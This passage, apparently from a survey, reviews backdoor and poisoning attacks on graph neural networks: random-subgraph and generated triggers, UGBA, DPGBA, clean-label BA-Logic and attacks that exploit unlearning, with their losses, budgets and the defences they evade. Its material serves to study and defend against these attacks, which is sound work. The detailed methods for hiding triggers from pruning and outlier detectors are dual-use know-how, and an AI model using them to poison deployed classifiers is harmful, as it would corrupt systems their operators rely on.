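| Goal | Any wrong class, for one chosen node or for as many nodes as possible | One chosen class for every node with the trigger, normal accuracy for the rest |
| Time of attack | Before training | Before training, and again whenever the attacker uses the trigger |
| What changes | Links between existing nodes, and features | New nodes with links and features, and some training labels |
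| Knowledge | Graph, features and training labels, but not the victim model | The same, but not the nodes that arrive later |
| Budget | $d + 2$ changes for one target, or about 5% of the edges | 10 to 160 poisoned nodes, with three fake nodes each |
| Surrogate | Two-layer linear GCN | Two-layer GCN |
| Test of unnoticeability | Degree distribution and, for Nettack, co-occurring words | Similar features at both ends of each new link |
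| Measure of success | Share of nodes misclassified after retraining | Share of nodes with the trigger that the model puts in the chosen class, and accuracy on clean nodes |

The success rates of poisoning and backdoor attacks are hard to compare. A backdoor has to produce one particular class, which is harder than producing any wrong class. But a backdoor attacker also changes the graph twice, once before training and again at test time, and UGBA's budget covers only the first set of changes. On the arXiv graph, UGBA poisons 160 nodes with 480 fake ones. The experiment then tests the trigger on about 17,000 new nodes, each of which needs three more fake nodes.

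Backdoors take much less computation when there are many targets. Dai and colleagues prepared a backdoor attack on the arXiv graph in 42 seconds and created each target's trigger in 0.0017 seconds. In the 2026 benchmark, Nettack took about 20 minutes to find one change for one target on the same graph, though on different hardware.

### A random subgraph as the trigger

The first graph backdoors attacked graph classification, where a model assigns one label to a whole graph. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, used three graph classification datasets. In one, each graph contains a Twitter user and the accounts connected to that user, and is labeled "fake" or "genuine".

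Their trigger is a random pattern of links, and the attack needs no surrogate model or optimisation. In 5% of the training graphs, the attacker picks a few nodes at random, replaces the links among them with the pattern, and changes the graph's label to the target class. For Twitter, the pattern covers 13 nodes, a fifth of the average graph. It has about 62 links, compared with about 41 among 13 typical nodes, so the model has to learn to detect an unusually dense patch.

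With this trigger, the model put 82% of the fake Twitter users in the "genuine" class. Its accuracy on clean graphs fell only from 71% to 69%. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a graph from another class ends up in the target class when the attacker leaves out part of the attack.

| Where the attacker inserts the trigger | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40% | 19% | 25% |
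| Training graphs only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Test graphs only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Both | 78% | 82% | 75% |

The first row gives the baseline needed to interpret any attack success rate. The clean model already mistook 40% of the illicit Bitcoin transactions for legitimate ones, so the backdoor added 38 percentage points to reach 78%. On COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaborations, inserting the pattern into the test graphs of a clean model produced about half of the backdoor's success rate. The later papers discussed here don't report this baseline in their main results.

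Using a new random pattern for every graph worked almost as well as using a fixed one, and succeeded 81% of the time on Twitter. Zhang and colleagues suspect the patterns are similar enough for the model to treat them alike.

They also tested a defence called randomized subsampling. The model classifies many copies of the test graph, each keeping only a random selection of node pairs, and the most common prediction becomes the final one. This lowered the attack's success rate on Twitter by 39 points and accuracy by 2 points. But when the trigger covered 30% of the average graph instead of 20%, the defence lowered the success rate by less than one point. The defence's certificate covered only triggers smaller than 10% of the average Twitter graph.

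### Triggers fitted to each input

Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) published their attack in *Graph Backdoor* the same month, and both papers claim to be the first. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues with the first backdoor on graph classification.

In GTA, an attack by Xi and colleagues, the attacker publishes a pre-trained model with a hidden backdoor, and the operator downloads it, adds a classifier and trains it further. Because the attacker changes the model's weights instead of the operator's data, there is no poisoning rate. In the main experiments, the attacker needs a sample of 1% of the operator's data.

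A small neural network generates a different trigger for each graph. It reads the features and links of the subgraph that the trigger will replace and produces new ones. The attacker solves

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*(g), g), \qquad \theta^*(g) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g).$$

The loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is small if the model represents graphs with the trigger $g$ similarly to graphs of the target class, and $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ is small if the model represents clean graphs as the original model did. Both losses compare internal representations because the attacker does not know which classifier the operator will add.

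With 1% of the data, GTA succeeded on 98.0% of the graphs in AIDS and 99.8% in Toxicant, two datasets of molecules. Accuracy on clean graphs fell by 1.4 and 0.4 points. GTA also worked on node classification, succeeding 89.7% of the time on a network of Bitcoin transactions and 69.1% on a network of Facebook pages, while accuracy fell by 0.9 and 2.4 points. Fitting the trigger to its surroundings helped considerably, since an optimised trigger that was the same for all targets reached only 68.6% and 59.6%. To make the triggers hard to detect, Xi and colleagues had each one replace a subgraph that already resembled it, and they avoided a pattern common to all attacked graphs.

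Later attacks on graph classification varied the position and number of triggers. *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) chooses the trigger's position with GNNExplainer, a tool that estimates how much each part of a graph contributes to a prediction. *BadImplant* (2026) plants several triggers at once, each with its own target class, and adds them to the graph instead of replacing part of it.

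### Fewer poisoned nodes and similar neighbours

When Dai and colleagues used these attacks to poison node classification, one of the two weaknesses they found was that the attacks needed many poisoned nodes on a large graph. On the arXiv graph, GTA succeeded on 37.4% of the targets with 80 poisoned nodes and needed 2,400 to reach 94.8%. The random subgraph attack succeeded on almost none of the targets with 80.

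The triggers were also easy to remove. Deleting the 10% of edges whose endpoints had the least similar features, a filter much like Jaccard-GCN's, lowered GTA's success rate from 94.8% to 1.4%.

UGBA addresses the first weakness by choosing which nodes to poison. It trains a GCN, groups the nodes of each class by their representations, and looks for nodes near the centre of a group, because a trigger that works on typical nodes will probably work on others. It avoids nodes with many links, because their false labels would spread to many neighbours and noticeably lower accuracy. A node's score is its distance from the centre plus a multiple of its degree. The paper's stated rule is to choose the nodes with the highest scores, but its reasoning requires choosing those with the lowest.

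To hide the trigger, UGBA adds a penalty to the generator's loss for each new link whose ends have a cosine similarity below a threshold $T$:

$$\sum_{(j,k)} \max\big(0,\; T - \mathrm{sim}(X_j, X_k)\big).$$

The sum covers the links inside the trigger and the link that attaches it. The threshold is 0.5 on three of the graphs and 0.8 on arXiv, where real neighbours are more alike.

The results are averages over three victim models (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT). The percentage in brackets is the share of all nodes.

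| Graph | Poisoned nodes | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with UGBA | UGBA success | GTA success after pruning | UGBA success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 (0.4%) | 83.1% | 83.9% | 97.0% | 17.6% | 98.9% |
| Pubmed | 40 (0.2%) | 84.9% | 85.1% | 92.3% | 28.1% | 92.9% |
| Flickr | 80 (0.1%) | 46.4% | 46.1% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 90.3% |
| arXiv | 160 (0.1%) | 65.5% | 64.1% | 96.6% | 0.0% | 93.1% |

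A stricter version of the filter also discards the labels of nodes at the deleted links, but UGBA still succeeded on at least 90% of the targets. Only about a tenth of the nodes have labels, so the poisoning rates are higher than they look. On Cora, the ten false labels make up roughly 4% of the training set.

UGBA also beat GNNGuard on arXiv, with a 96.9% success rate compared with 42.3% for TDGIA, the strongest injection attack in the KDD-CUP setting. But TDGIA is an evasion attack, while UGBA's victim model has learned to respond to the trigger, so the gap reflects the attacker's access to the training data as well as the quality of the attack.

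### What comes from earlier attacks

The backdoor papers name some of their sources. Zhang and colleagues say that image backdoors largely inspired their threat model, so the trigger, the target class and the preserved accuracy did not come from Nettack or Metattack. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) cites node injection research for its trigger and, like injection attacks, writes the fake nodes as extra rows and columns of the two matrices.

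UGBA has the clearest link to Metattack. Finding the best trigger is again a bilevel problem, and Dai and colleagues cite Metattack for approximating the inner problem with a few training steps (five in UGBA). Unlike Metattack, which takes the gradient through the training steps, UGBA treats the surrogate's weights as constants when it improves the trigger.

This shortcut made Metattack nearly harmless. It probably works for a backdoor because the trigger is still present at test time and directly affects the prediction, and a gradient computed with fixed weights captures that effect.

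Other similarities do not prove that backdoor attacks derive from earlier poisoning attacks. GTA treats the trigger as a hyperparameter of training, just as Metattack treats the graph, but Xi and colleagues introduce their objective without referring to Metattack. UGBA's similarity penalty resembles the homophily term that Chen, Yang and colleagues had added to injection attacks a year earlier. Dai and colleagues compare UGBA with an attack from that paper but justify the penalty with their own pruning experiment. They describe the attacker's access to the training data simply as the usual setting for poisoning. They mention Nettack mainly as an example of what they want to avoid, which is searching separately for every target and changing links that the attacker does not control.

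### Triggers that pass an outlier detector

In *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that a different filter removes UGBA's triggers completely. The filter, DOMINANT, compresses a graph's features and links, then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs typical nodes well and unusual ones badly, so an operator can drop the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. On Pubmed, this lowered UGBA's success rate against a GCN from 92.3% to zero and hardly affected accuracy.

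The weakness is that cosine similarity ignores the size of the features. The vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a similarity of 1, even if no real node has a feature value above 1. UGBA's generator exploits this by giving fake nodes very large feature values, which the victim learns more easily.

DPGBA, an attack by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, trains its generator against its own detector, which learns to tell fake nodes from typical real ones. More natural triggers are also weaker, so DPGBA compensates with two changes to the loss. The first pulls the representations of poisoned nodes toward each other and toward the target class. The second weights each node by $e^{-p}$, where $p$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class, so a node on which the trigger fails counts up to 2.7 times as much as one on which it already works.

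The results are again averages over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT.

| Graph | Poisoned nodes | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with DPGBA | Success, no defence | Success after outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 (0.4%) | 83.9% | 83.6% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Pubmed | 40 (0.2%) | 85.1% | 85.1% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Flickr | 160 (0.2%) | 46.0% | 45.9% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| arXiv | 565 (0.3%) | 65.9% | 65.6% | 95.1% | over 90% |

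This defence reduced the success rates of GTA and UGBA to zero on all four graphs. The poisoning budget was twice that of the UGBA paper on Flickr and three and a half times on arXiv, so the table does not show that DPGBA would work on those graphs with as few poisoned nodes as the UGBA paper used.

### Backdoors with correct labels

UGBA and DPGBA rely on false labels, which an attacker cannot supply if the operator's staff assign the labels. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker attaches triggers only to training nodes that already belong to the target class and does not change their labels. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) shows that the earlier attacks do much worse under this restriction. With 100 poisoned nodes on Pubmed, UGBA succeeded on 71.1% of the targets, DPGBA on 64.2% and GTA on 38.4%. Tripling the number of poisoned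 nodes changed these rates by less than half a percentage point.

Their explanation is that training can fit the label without the trigger, because a correctly labelled paper already has the words and neighbours typical of its topic. To check this, they measured what share of the three most important nodes for a prediction belonged to the trigger. On Cora, it was 42% for UGBA and lower for the other attacks.

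A theorem in the paper is supposed to support the explanation, but it says little about real graphs. If $\gamma$ is the trigger's share of the important nodes, the probability that the attack succeeds is at most

$$2m\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\lVert\mu_t-\mu_y\rVert^2}{2m\,S^2}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of features, $d$ the node's degree, $S$ the largest feature value, and $\mu_t$ and $\mu_y$ the average features of the target class and the node's own class. The bound does rise with $\gamma$. But with Pubmed's 500 features, $S = 1$ and averages one unit apart, a node would need about 6,900 links before the bound fell below 1, even if $\gamma$ were zero. For any ordinary node, the theorem allows every success rate.

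The attack itself, BA-Logic, makes the trigger important on purpose. It poisons nodes of the target class about which a clean GCN is uncertain, since their own features explain the label least. It also adds a term to the generator's loss:

$$\max\Big(0,\; T - \sum_{g \in \text{trigger}} S_g + \sum_{c \in \text{real neighbours}} S_c\Big).$$

Here $S_g$ and $S_c$ measure how much the target-class score changes when a node's features change slightly. The term reaches zero once the trigger outweighs the real nodes by the margin $T$. Without this margin, the generator could raise the trigger's importance indefinitely and ruin the model's accuracy.

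The next table shows the results for a GCN. All attacks leave the labels correct.

| Graph | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with BA-Logic | BA-Logic success | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.8% | 83.6% | 98.5% | 68.3% |
| Pubmed | 86.4% | 86.0% | 96.8% | 71.2% |
| Flickr | 46.2% | 46.1% | 100.0% | 69.7% |
| arXiv | 66.6% | 65.8% | 98.0% | 69.7% |

The earlier attacks' success rates on Pubmed nearly match those from the test with 100 poisoned nodes, so their budget was probably also 100 nodes, or 0.5% of the total.

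Zhang and colleagues then tested eight defences on arXiv. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Defence | UGBA | DPGBA | BA-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 69.7% | 59.0% | 98.0% |
| Pruning dissimilar links | 62.3% | 17.4% | 96.8% |
| RobustGCN | 44.5% | 29.7% | 97.0% |
| GNNGuard | 40.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| RIGBD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| Explainability regularisation | 44.4% | 51.7% | 80.1% |
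| Gradient masking | 49.9% | 46.3% | 92.4% |
| Collaborative defence | 42.5% | 48.4% | 85.4% |
| Sampling and masking | 40.9% | 47.1% | 81.1% |

Pruning barely affects UGBA, which keeps its fake nodes similar to their neighbours, but stops most attacks by DPGBA, which is trained to pass an outlier detector instead. As with harmful edges, a trigger avoids the trait its designers considered but may still show another.

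The same may be true of BA-Logic. Like UGBA, it relies on cosine similarity, but this comparison does not include the outlier detector that removed all of UGBA's triggers. Zhang and colleagues designed the last four defences themselves, and all four penalise a model for relying too heavily on a few samples. These defences worked better against BA-Logic than most of the existing ones, and a team that wanted to defeat the attack might improve on them. The table does not give accuracy on clean nodes, so it does not show how much each defence lowers it.

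Leaving the labels correct makes the attack more realistic in one respect, but the attacker then has to know which nodes the operator uses as labelled examples of the target class and attach fake nodes to exactly those. Zhang and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the victim model, but in the terms used here it is gray-box. They give Twitter's labels for fake accounts as an example of data too well protected to change, but outsiders probably cannot read those labels either.

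The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) also describes a "clean-graph" backdoor, which adds no nodes or links before training and leaves the features unchanged.

### Harm that begins with a deletion request

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR can require a platform to delete a user's data, and the platform may also have to remove the data's influence from its trained models. Retraining without the deleted nodes does this exactly but takes time, so approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) exploits this adjustment. The attacker adds fake nodes that do little harm during training and later asks the operator to delete them, and the model's accuracy falls only when the operator unlearns them.

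A common form of unlearning takes gradient steps that keep the loss low on the remaining nodes and raise it on the deleted ones. With one step of size $\eta$, the new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\sum_{v\ \text{kept}} \mathcal{L}_v \;-\; \gamma \sum_{v\ \text{deleted}} \mathcal{L}_v\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ now sets how strongly the model should forget.

This can go wrong in a model with one weight $w$. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ on the real data and $\tfrac12(3w-3)^2$ on a fake node. Both losses are lowest at $w = 1$, so adding the fake node does not change the best weight. If training stops at $w = 0.9$, the loss on the real data is 0.005, and the gradients are −0.1 for the real data and −0.9 for the fake node. Unlearning the fake node with $\eta = \gamma = 1$ moves the weight by $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, to 0.1, and raises the loss on the real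 data to 0.405. The weight moves away from its best value because the fake node's gradient is nine times as large as the real data's.

The attacker searches for features and links that maximize this effect, using a surrogate model and its predicted labels for the unlabelled nodes, much as Meta-Self does. The objective also includes a term to keep other users' deletions from triggering the damage. In the printed definition, the attacker measures the damage after the fake nodes are deleted, but on a graph that still contains them. An operator would normally remove them from that graph too.

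Zhang and colleagues say that their problem becomes ordinary poisoning if unlearning leaves the weights unchanged. This is the most explicit link to earlier poisoning among the attacks in this section. They distinguish their attack from backdoors because the attacker uses a deletion request instead of a trigger at test time.

They report that the attack significantly reduced accuracy on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Flickr, in tests with a two-layer GCN and three unlearning methods. Its budget is much larger than UGBA's. The attack adds fake nodes equal to 5% of the graph's nodes, with five links each. On Cora, this means about 135 fake nodes and 675 new links, or 12% of the number of existing links.

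The operator can't simply refuse the request, since the law may require the deletion. But retraining from scratch without the fake nodes would remove their influence, including the harm. Some unlearning methods divide the graph into parts, train a separate model on each, and retrain only the affected models, which should also avoid the problem with less computation. Like NIPA, the attack assumes that the operator trains on labels that new accounts choose for themselves.
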